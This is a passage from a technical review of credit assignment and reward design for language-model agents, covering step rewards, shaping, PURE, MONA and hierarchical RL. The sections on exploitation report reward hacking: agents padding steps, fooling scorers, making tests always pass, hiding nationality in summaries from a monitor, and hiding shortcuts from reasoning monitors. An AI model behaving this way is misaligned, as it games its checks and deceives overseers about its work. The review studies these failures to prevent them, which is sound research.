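where $h_t$ is the history so far, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's policy before the update and $\beta$ sets the scale. If $\pi_\phi$ makes an action twice as likely as the old policy did, the reward is $0.69\beta$. If it makes the action half as likely, the reward is $-0.69\beta$. iStar combines these step rewards with an advantage for the whole attempt and keeps retraining $\pi_\phi$ as the agent improves. It outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods in WebShop and in a visual version of Sokoban.

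However, training a model to separate good attempts from bad ones constrains only the sum of its step rewards, so the model can get the sum right and still penalize the wrong step. Fan and colleagues tested ImplicitPRM, a related method, on finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution. It scored 26.7 out of 100 after training on 3,200 labeled solutions and 41.5 after 197,000. iStar's step rewards may be better because its scoring model keeps learning from the agent's new attempts, but these results suggest implicit rewards are weak at locating errors.

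### Learning to judge steps from results

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, trains a judge to reason in writing about an attempt, label each step as valid or invalid, and predict whether the attempt succeeded. The judge's reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, so the step labels receive no direct feedback. But a judge that finds the mistakes is more likely to predict the result correctly, so training also strengthens careful checking.

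On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, 3,200 outcome labels were enough to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. Some other scores are below. The judges differ in size and training data, so only large differences in score mean much.

| Judge | Source of training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shep | sampled continuations | 28.9 |
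| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human step labels | 56.5 |
| SCAN, 4B | sampled continuations | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | no special training | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | results only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | no special training | 87.9 |

The 56.5 relies on human labels from Lightman and colleagues. The comparison with TIPS shows that a capable model no longer needs step labels to become a good judge of mathematical steps. Uesato and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2022, when their outcome reward model learned to track correct reasoning. The comparison doesn't show that outcome labels are better than human ones, because TIPS used a newer model that reasons before it judges.

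The gains were much smaller for agents. On AgentProcessBench, which covers web research and tool use, the same 4B model found the first error in 43.7% of cases before training and 49.1% after. An 8B model improved from 41.5% to 46.0% overall but got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

Fan and colleagues' theory explains why the benefit might shrink. Let $D$ be the result, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning and $R$ what the model can tell about the attempt before reasoning. They proved that

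$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the steps. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the result, the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew every step label.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, so the result has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the judge's final prediction is wrong 10% of the time, at most 0.47 bits remain. If the step labels fully determine the result, the reasoning must therefore contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the labels. But if someone who knew every step label would still predict the result wrongly 15% of the time, the bound falls by another 0.61 bits, which makes it negative and therefore uninformative. In mathematics, valid steps nearly always lead to the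 right answer, but an agent can act sensibly throughout and still fail because a website is down.

### Costs by type of task

Whether rewarding steps or rewarding results takes fewer resources therefore depends on who can check the result, who can check a step, and how closely the two are connected.

| Task | Checking the result | Checking a step | Do good steps predict success? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
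| Mathematics with known answers | automatic | a person or trained judge reads the solution | almost always | a right answer hides faulty reasoning |
| Household simulation | automatic | a program checks the state, or the agent restarts from it | usually | a recoverable mistake counts as a good step |
| Web research with known answers | automatic | a judge estimates whether a search helped | less reliably | a sensible search gets blame for a failure elsewhere |
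| Proofs and reports without a short answer | an expert reads all of it | the expert marks the first mistake | often for proofs, less for reports | the expert misses a mistake or disagrees with others |

Rewarding results has the clearest advantage in mathematics problems with known answers, where checking an answer takes almost no work and the checks can also be used to train a model that judges steps well. In a simulated household, checking steps can be nearly as easy, and it helps most when the agent rarely finishes the task. In web research, step labels are more expensive and less reliable, so some of the detail a developer pays for may be wrong.

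Labeling individual steps usually takes more work than judging the result, but the difference is small for proofs and reports. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution has no easily checked answer, an expert has to look for its first mistake to decide whether it is correct. Marking where that mistake occurs adds little work.

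## What do agents learn to exploit under step rewards and outcome rewards?

A step reward that is easy to provide can still teach the wrong behavior. Suppose a developer allows 50 turns for the cup task and adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent picks up the cup. An agent that goes straight through the task gets 1.1. An agent that picks up the cup twenty times, putting it down in between, gets 2.0 without washing anything. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior the designer didn't want. More accurate credit assignment wouldn't prevent it, because the pick-ups did earn the reward.

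The developer could instead reward changes in a progress score. If the score is 0.1 while the agent holds the cup and 0 otherwise, picking the cup up gives a reward of 0.1 and putting it down gives a reward of -0.1, so repeating the two actions gives no net reward.

### Paying for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change at every step:

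$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a bonus of the form $F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the task's own reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential $\Phi$ is. For any bonus that doesn't have this form, some task exists in which the bonus makes a worse policy optimal.

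The proof rests on cancellation. Over an attempt of $T$ turns, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, and the agent can't change its starting state. The same sum from any later state $s$ shows that every action's value falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages stay the same.

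The shaping rewards still help because they arrive earlier. Suppose the potential is 1/3 once the agent has found the cup, 2/3 once the cup is clean, and 0 when the attempt ends. With $\gamma = 1$, finding and cleaning the cup each give a reward of 1/3. Placing it then gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 in the right cabinet and −2/3 in the wrong one. The failed attempt still totals zero, but its last segment now gets a negative reward. If the potential is the critic's value function, the task reward plus $F$ equals $\delta_t$, the one-turn bootstrapped advantage.

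The guarantee for potential-based shaping requires training to subtract all the added reward by the end of the episode. Suppose a language model scores progress from the agent's messages, and the agent writes that the cup is clean without washing it. If the score rises by 0.6 and training never subtracts the increase, the agent keeps a reward of 0.6 for a false claim. The guarantee also doesn't cover a scorer that grades steps directly, since its grades need not be differences between potentials. Zhang treats scores from critics, process reward models and judges as proxies until researchers calibrate them against actual continuations or changed actions.

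The theorem also does not repair a faulty task reward. If the final check accepts a dirty cup, skipping the washing remains optimal with or without the extra rewards. Some designers use bonuses that the theorem does not cover and limit the damage in other ways. Dietterich keeps his pseudo-rewards out of the upper level's values, and before training ends, the Kimi Team phases out its bonus for creating sub-agents.

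### Adding up step scores, or taking the worst

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a language model trains on learned step scores. The scorer learned from human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. In one published example, a solution to a geometry problem has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, and the scorer correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps.

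| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Worst-step value | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
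| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Standard reinforcement learning uses the sum of rewards, which makes the planning steps more likely and every calculation step less likely, including the correct ones. The model therefore learned to raise its reward by planning without ever solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step $w$:

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

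Here $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $n$ is the number of steps. Good steps can no longer make up for a bad one, and a longer solution can't accumulate a larger value. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls, then adds the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

The smoothed column uses $\tau = 1$. Training used 0.1, which is closer to the exact minimum.

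This protection makes PURE's credit assignment less detailed. With the exact minimum, the correct planning steps get the same −0.70 as the worst mistake, much as correct steps share the penalty for a wrong final answer under outcome rewards. The wrong steps after that mistake get no penalty.

With summed step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With PURE, the same model reached 49.3% using step scores alone, compared with 48.3% using only final-answer rewards. On one of the tests, PURE also reached the same accuracy as final-answer rewards in only about 30% as many training steps, though this comparison doesn't count the human labels used to train the scorer.

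PURE combined with known answers for a tenth of the problems did best, at 53.3%. Nine tenths of its 5-point lead over training on answers alone comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. The combination also led with two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the evidence that it does better is stronger than the evidence for the size of its lead.

PURE delayed gaming but didn't end it. In one run that used only step scores, the scores kept rising after step 270 while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it rated these openings highly even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum may also encourage such replies, because another step can lower a solution's value but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw gaming in every run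 that relied on step scores alone, whereas the run with some known answers stayed stable.

### Padding and needless tool calls

When step rewards are summed and harmless steps earn something, an agent can learn to increase its total by adding needless steps. If each harmless step earns 0.05, restating the task forty times earns 2.0. If every valid search earns 0.05, twenty needless searches earn 1.0, as much as finishing the cup task.

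Rewarding the share of calls that are valid removes the incentive to make more calls without limit, but an agent can still raise its share by adding trivial valid calls. An agent with one valid call and one invalid call has a share of 50%, and adding eight trivial valid calls raises it to 90%. A penalty for each call discourages both behaviors, but if the penalty is too high, the agent skips searches it needs.

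A formula meant to be neutral can also reward a particular length. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other solutions in the group at every step. When two solutions had equal totals, this penalized the one with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which a process reward model can't check step by step. A baseline applied to each token and scaled by the maximum length instead of the actual length avoided the problem.

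### When the final check is weak

A final-answer check can also accept padded solutions. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the reward combined known answers with step scores at double strength. At training step 361, the answer checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving these solutions a reward of zero didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

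Agents that can change their environment have more ways to pass a check. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a frontier model that had to repair a code repository during training and noted in its reasoning that it could make the test check always pass. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking across a range of open models and training settings, so the problem isn't specific to one company's methods.

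A developer who finds one of these flaws can fix it fairly directly by writing a better check. The problem is harder when each step looks acceptable but the steps together form a plan that nobody would approve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. At least two of the steps are necessary for the high return, so none is sufficient alone.

In the main example, an agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A language model grades the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's reward depends on how many tests it passes. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones are equally correct, but the agent's code passes only half of the thorough ones.

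| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the agent's choice of tests with the total reward, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. This credit is accurate, because trivial tests do increase the reward. In this case, more accurate credit assignment helps the agent learn this exploit sooner.

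### Blocking credit from later steps

Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), deliberately stops later rewards from reaching earlier decisions. The agent chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\;\bigl[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Rewards after the current step don't count, as if $\gamma$ were 0. In the programming example, writing either kind of test earns 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests trivial. MONA would also break the pick-up loop, because putting the cup down earns nothing on that turn and the reward for picking it up again doesn't count toward that action.

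A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. The agent heads for the sink because the overseer expects this to help, even though the reward for a clean cup arrives later. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

Approval of individual steps can keep an agent from learning to exploit the reward only if the approval does not depend on what the action actually led to. This rules out critics trained on outcomes, sampled continuations and most other sources of step credit for language-model agents. They all estimate how much an action raised the later reward, so an exploit that raises the reward also earns credit.

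Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing tests and code.** The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It scored well on its own tests but badly on high-quality tests kept out of training. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and did better on the separate tests.
- **Judging loan applications.** The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. By design, the correct decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
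- **Pushing blocks.** The agent earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and the attempt ended when a camera saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested causation by changing only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality flagged almost none from either agent, so its reports alone would have suggested that both were complying.

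These experiments use small settings built for the purpose. The language-model tasks have two steps each, and Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiments show that blocking credit can remove an incentive to cheat, but they don't show how well MONA works over the dozens of turns in a real agent task.

The incentive returned in a further test on loans, where the overseer based its approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The agent learned to steer this copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Freezing the later stage, as the Kimi Team does with sub-agents, therefore doesn't stop an earlier stage from exploiting it.

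### What MONA may cost

MONA agents will almost always earn less of the measured reward, which is a real loss when that reward is accurate. An agent might open the cabinet before fetching the cup because its hands will be full later. If the overseer doesn't see the point, the agent won't learn to do this, however much time it saves. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move that MONA would probably not have found because it looked like a blunder to expert Go players at first.

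The experiments don't give a single figure for the performance lost, but the block-pushing task shows how it varies. In this task, the agent was allowed to plan several steps ahead, and errors were added to the overseer's approval. An agent that considered only one step solved the task when approval was accurate. With poor approval, it needed to look further ahead, but looking too far led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, the agent could solve the task without cheating at some intermediate horizon, though a developer would have to find that horizon.

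MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. The programming agent could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected output, or present a bad action persuasively enough to win approval. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. In a hierarchical agent, this limits how long a sub-goal can last if the overseer approves whole segments. They developed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer follow, and don't recommend it for current systems, where better monitoring is usually enough.

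### A penalty on written reasoning

Monitoring often relies on the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. Penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut can teach the model to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose passing a check gives a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes half the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.6. The average reward is then 0.5 for the honest attempt, 0.3 for the shortcut if the model mentions it, and 0.9 if it doesn't.

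In October 2026, Google described its approach to the safety of its Gemini 4 Argon model in a blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The report analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

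Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while over the same period features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model's behavior was improving.

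In a similar run where the training signal was no longer computed from the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation because it makes it less likely that the model would have stopped mentioning shortcuts anyway, though it is only one comparison between small runs.

OpenAI's researchers had already warned against penalizing a model's thoughts about cheating. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes their conclusion that this may help in the short run but leaves some of the misbehavior and can teach the model to hide its intent. But keeping reasoning out of the reward takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts a technical error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected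 two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time.

A reward applied only to a model's final output can also change its reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a task that a model could solve only by reading or altering the program that checked its answer. Penalizing the final output for mentioning this could also make the reasoning less open. In the tests on open models, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model caused the models' reasoning to describe a genuine attempt to solve the problem, even though they still cheated.

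### What to train on and what to watch

A reward signal is safer to train on when the agent can't raise it without doing the task. A program that checks whether the right cup is clean and in the right cabinet nearly meets this standard, and the same kind of check can supply the potential function for progress rewards. Checking against known answers to mathematics problems is nearly as good, although repetitive solutions passed the check. Learned step scores are riskier, and PURE's results support using them for a limited time, alongside some known answers, and stopping when the scores and the answer checks diverge.

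Developers need a measure that isn't used in training to notice that divergence. Cheng and colleagues recorded correct answers in the run that didn't reward them, and Farquhar and colleagues held out a set of good tests. Without these measures, both runs would have looked successful. A developer who adds such a measure to the reward gains a training signal but then needs a new independent check.

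It is better to observe a model's written reasoning than to train on it, because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Developers can still use the reasoning to fix the reward. If an agent writes that the final check will accept a dirty cup, the developer can make the check test for cleanliness, which removes the reward for the shortcut without giving the agent an incentive to hide it.

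## Is better credit assignment the reason hierarchical agents learn faster?

Even when the reward can't be gamed, a hierarchical agent may outperform a flat one for reasons other than credit assignment. A hierarchy changes what the agent tries as well as how it learns from the results. Dayan and Hinton attributed their maze agent's speed to exploration, and options helped Sutton and colleagues' agents in the first episode, before they had received any reward.

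In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They tested four explanations.

| | Longer decisions | More meaningful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | rewards pass through fewer upper-level decisions | the value of "go two meters east" is easier to learn than the value of a force on one joint |
| **Exploration** | the agent keeps to one course long enough to get somewhere new | trying random destinations covers more ground than trying random joint forces |

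Longer decisions help exploration because they carry the agent farther. An agent that takes 100 random steps along a line typically ends up about 10 steps from its starting point. If it spends the same 100 steps keeping each random direction for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

### Separating exploration from learning

The tests used the simulated ant from the HIRO experiments in four tasks. The ant had to follow a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target in the open, and do the same in a maze. HIRO and other hierarchical agents did well within 10 million steps, while flat agents made almost no progress.

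HIRO's manager normally sets a goal every 10 steps. Nachum and colleagues varied this interval separately for training the manager and for collecting experience. In training, an interval of one step was clearly too short for the corridor and the first pushing task, but once the interval was longer than that, increasing it further didn't consistently help. Longer intervals during collection tended to help in every task except the corridor. Even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made progress where flat agents made almost none, so longer intervals couldn't explain the whole gap.

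Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and HIRO's (30%). If meaningful goals made learning easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO despite sharing its experience. It did slightly worse in the corridor and about as well in the other three tasks, provided it learned from multi-step returns.

A multi-step return adds up the rewards from $n$ steps before it bootstraps:

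$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n\, Q\bigl(s_{t+n},\pi(s_{t+n})\bigr)$$

In the cup task with $n = 2$, the first successful pass gives a value to turns five and six, the second to turns three and four, and the third to turns one and two. The reward reaches the first turn in three passes, as it did with three options, but the agent still chooses single actions. For the shadow agent, $n = 3$ worked best. A flat agent that used multi-step returns without HIRO's experience still made almost no progress.

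The shadow test doesn't fully separate the two effects. HIRO's experience was useful partly because HIRO had already learned from its rewards, so hierarchical credit assignment may have helped produce the data that the shadow agent used. Nachum and colleagues' last test avoids this problem because it has no manager at all. They built two exploration methods from flat agents:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one agent on the task reward and another to reach random goals. At regular intervals, it picks one of them at random to act, choosing the task agent 80% of the time.
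- **Switching Ensemble** trains five agents on the task reward and regularly picks one of them at random to act.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble both used three-step returns, and each came close to the hierarchical agents in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the ant had to push the small block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when the ant had to push a block out of its way. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps was nearly always better than switching at every step.

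Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration. Hierarchical training helped only because it used multi-step returns, and meaningful goals had a negligible effect on learning. This fits de Vries and colleagues' analysis, in which an upper-level update works like a conventional update over many steps. Propagating rewards faster does improve credit assignment, but a flat agent can get the same benefit by changing its update rule.

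Hierarchical agents also benefited from having separate networks for different policies. Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged these into one network with several outputs. The successful "flat" methods also had several networks, so they were more complex than a single ordinary agent.

As Nachum and colleagues recount, Jong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2008. They found that options mainly helped exploration, and only when the designer built in a lot of knowledge about the task. Most of the other gains came from reusing stored experience, which a flat agent can do just as well.

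The 2019 result may not hold for tasks with a single reward at the end, because the frequent rewards in HIRO's navigation tasks leave little delay for a hierarchy to shorten. A single final reward would make credit assignment harder, but it would also be harder to find, so either better credit assignment or better exploration could explain more of the hierarchy's advantage. The study also covered only hierarchies with fixed intervals and didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks.

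### When a hierarchy reduces the data needed

In their more recent overview, Klissarov and colleagues still list credit assignment as a separate benefit, alongside exploration and transfer. Theoretical work explains more clearly when a hierarchy reduces the data an agent needs, though the reason is not always the expected one.

*A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) starts from the familiar idea that longer actions shorten the planning problem. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks in which the reward that a learner loses during learning without the hierarchy grows at least as fast as $2^{W/2}$, which is 1,024 for $W = 20$. A learner that already has the right hierarchy only needs to plan at step 0 and step $W+1$. But the same paper describes tasks that seem to fit a hierarchy and still force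 the learner into a policy that loses reward in proportion to episode length.

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, study the harder case where both levels learn at once. Their example is a building with $M$ rooms that all work the same way, each with $S$ positions and $A$ possible actions. The upper level makes $D$ decisions, each lasting $H$ steps. When the total reward is at most 1, as in the cup task, the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target policy's return is at most on the order of

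$$\text{flat: } \frac{M\,S\,A\,D^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } \frac{S\,A\,D^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and when the permitted chance of failure is small. With 100 rooms, the hierarchical bound is 100 times lower.

However, the saving comes from learning how to move around one room and using that knowledge in all the others. It doesn't come from having a shorter sequence of decisions, because $D$ and $H$ appear in both bounds in the same way. Jonsson and colleagues also discuss a 2020 result by Wen and colleagues, who obtain a similar saving with an algorithm that doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. Both savings depend on knowing that parts of the task repeat.

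When rewards can arrive at every step, the hierarchical bound gains a factor of $H^2$, so it is lower than the flat bound only if $H^2 < M$. If each decision lasts 10 steps, the building must have more than 100 rooms. These are upper bounds for two related algorithms, so they don't prove that every flat method needs more data.

For the guarantee to hold, a sub-policy that is nearly optimal for its own sub-task must also end in nearly the same states as the best sub-policy, with nearly the same probabilities, and collect nearly the same task reward. Suppose a worker gets a reward of 1 for putting the cup in the right cabinet and 0.99 for putting it in the cabinet next to it. A worker that always chooses the neighboring cabinet is nearly optimal for its sub-task, so the upper level can't rely on a nearly optimal worker to put the cup in the right cabinet. In every example that Jonsson and colleagues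 know to meet their conditions, the best policy for each sub-task always ends in one particular state.

In their experiments, the number of episodes the hierarchical algorithm needed to certify its policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm was too slow to run on grids larger than 10 by 10 rooms. With only a few rooms, the flat algorithm certified its policy sooner, although the hierarchical one found a good policy in fewer episodes.

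The same question about exploration applies to language-model agents, because writing a sub-goal can change what the model does next, before any training. In HiPER's ablation, the plan format alone accounted for nearly half of the lead over ordinary PPO. A developer could investigate this with a version of the shadow test, training a flat model on a hierarchical agent's attempts to see how much of the lead remains.

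More selective credit can also help without a hierarchy. Zhang describes CARL, which updates only the actions where the model was most uncertain. It matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates, though this doesn't mean it needed fewer attempts.

### What correct credit would mean

Faster learning doesn't prove that an algorithm assigned credit correctly. HICRA, for example, favors planning phrases by design, whether or not they contributed to success, and it often improves accuracy. Judging whether credit was assigned correctly requires a definition of correct credit that doesn't depend on any particular estimator.

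Zhang defines credit by intervention. Restore everything to how it was just before a decision, replace that decision, let the attempt continue, and compare the results:

$$\Delta = \mathbb E\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \;\middle|\; z,\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\right]$$

Here $a$ is the original decision and $a'$ is a replacement drawn from a chosen distribution $q$. The state $z$ includes everything that could affect what happens next, whether or not it appears in the log. The protocol $\rho$ specifies which policy continues and for how long, how the result is scored, and how randomness is handled.

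The credit a decision gets therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose the agent always succeeds after opening the right cabinet, succeeds 30% of the time after opening the wrong one, and succeeds 90% of the time overall from the point where it chooses.

| Replacement for opening the wrong cabinet | Success rate with the replacement | Credit for the original action |
|---|---|---|
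| the agent's usual mix of choices | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| always the right cabinet | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| another, equally bad cabinet | 0.3 | 0 |

The first row is the ordinary advantage. Leave-one-out credit is a similar comparison in which the worker is removed. Changing $\rho$ also changes the result. For example, if a more careful agent took over after turn five and always corrected the mistake, opening the wrong cabinet would do no harm.

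Zhang shows that restored reruns estimate this quantity without bias, as long as both actions are possible in that state and both branches follow the same protocol. The estimate can still be noisy. With success rates of 0.3 and 0.9, 100 independent pairs of reruns give a standard error of about 0.05. Measuring a difference of 0.02 between two success rates near 0.5, with a standard error of 0.01, takes about 5,000 pairs.

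### Why logs can leave even the sign unknown

Without reruns, a log may not show whether an action helped or hurt. This happens in Zhang's example, where a hidden condition determines the agent's action. If the condition is equally likely to be 0 or 1, two different worlds could produce the same log.

| Hidden condition | Action in the log | Result in the log | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
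|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | success | B would succeed | B would fail |
| 1 | B | success | A would fail | A would succeed |

In world 1, B always works and A works half the time, so choosing B over A has an average effect of +1/2. In world 2, A always works and B works half the time, so the effect is −1/2. A million more attempts would leave the log just as ambiguous, but restoring a single attempt where the agent chose B and trying A instead would settle which world it is.

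The counterexample works because the agent's choice depends on something missing from the log. This is a serious risk with human demonstrations, since a person may react to something unrecorded. The risk is smaller when a language model samples its own actions and the log contains everything it read. The model's choice is then random given the log, so comparing many attempts from the same point can reveal the effect, provided both actions occur often enough. The problem returns if the logged history is shortened or a screenshot is missing.

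### Re-feeding text is not restoring a state

Many methods try to return to an earlier point by giving a language model the same text again, but this may not reproduce even the model's internal state. The model stores intermediate results as it writes, and recomputing them from the text can introduce small rounding differences.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on grade school math problems. At points where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, he compared how often each choice led to the right answer, using four continuations per choice in the main test. He made this comparison twice from the stored state and once by re-feeding the text.

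| Comparison with the first run | Credit changed sign, or to or from zero | Credit reversed from positive to negative or vice versa |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat from the stored state | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| Re-feed the text | 33.8% | 3.9% |

The percentages cover cases where at least one of the three runs gave nonzero credit. The errors from re-feeding roughly averaged out, so methods that average over many tokens should be fairly safe from them. Methods that pick out a few critical tokens are more vulnerable. Only 68% of the tokens selected in either the original or the re-fed run were selected in both, compared with 84% when Matteson repeated the run from the stored state. In a further test, software that makes the calculations independent of how the computer groups requests removed every difference.

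For agents, the bigger obstacle is that a rerun also has to restore the simulator, files or browser. Zhang notes that resetting these can take seconds to minutes, and some actions, such as sending a message to a real service, can't be undone. He recommends that researchers state exactly what they restored and repeat identical reruns to measure the noise.

### A fair comparison

Reruns from a restored state can test whether credit is accurate. Testing whether accurate credit speeds up learning requires a training experiment that changes only the credit estimator and keeps the model, prompt format, data, optimizer, additional rewards and number of attempts the same.

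The number of attempts has to include any reruns used to calculate credit. The 120 turns of continuations in the earlier cup example would be enough for 20 more complete attempts. A method that uses these continuations should therefore be compared with a simpler one that gets the extra attempts. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares more attempts with finer credit under a fixed computing budget. He conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

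Even a well-matched experiment won't keep exploration equal throughout, because the agents gather different experience once the two estimators produce different policies. To compare only the estimators' accuracy, a researcher can apply both to the same stored attempts and check their scores against reruns from restored states.

Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models shows how often authors report the basic controls.

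| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that credits whole attempts | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit assignment component | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| Only partly matched conditions | 21 |
| A numerical measurement of the extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

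Nearly all of the 42 papers have some form of ablation, but fewer than half fully match the conditions, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. This makes small differences between methods hard to trust. The papers aren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

### Research tasks are much shorter than deployed ones

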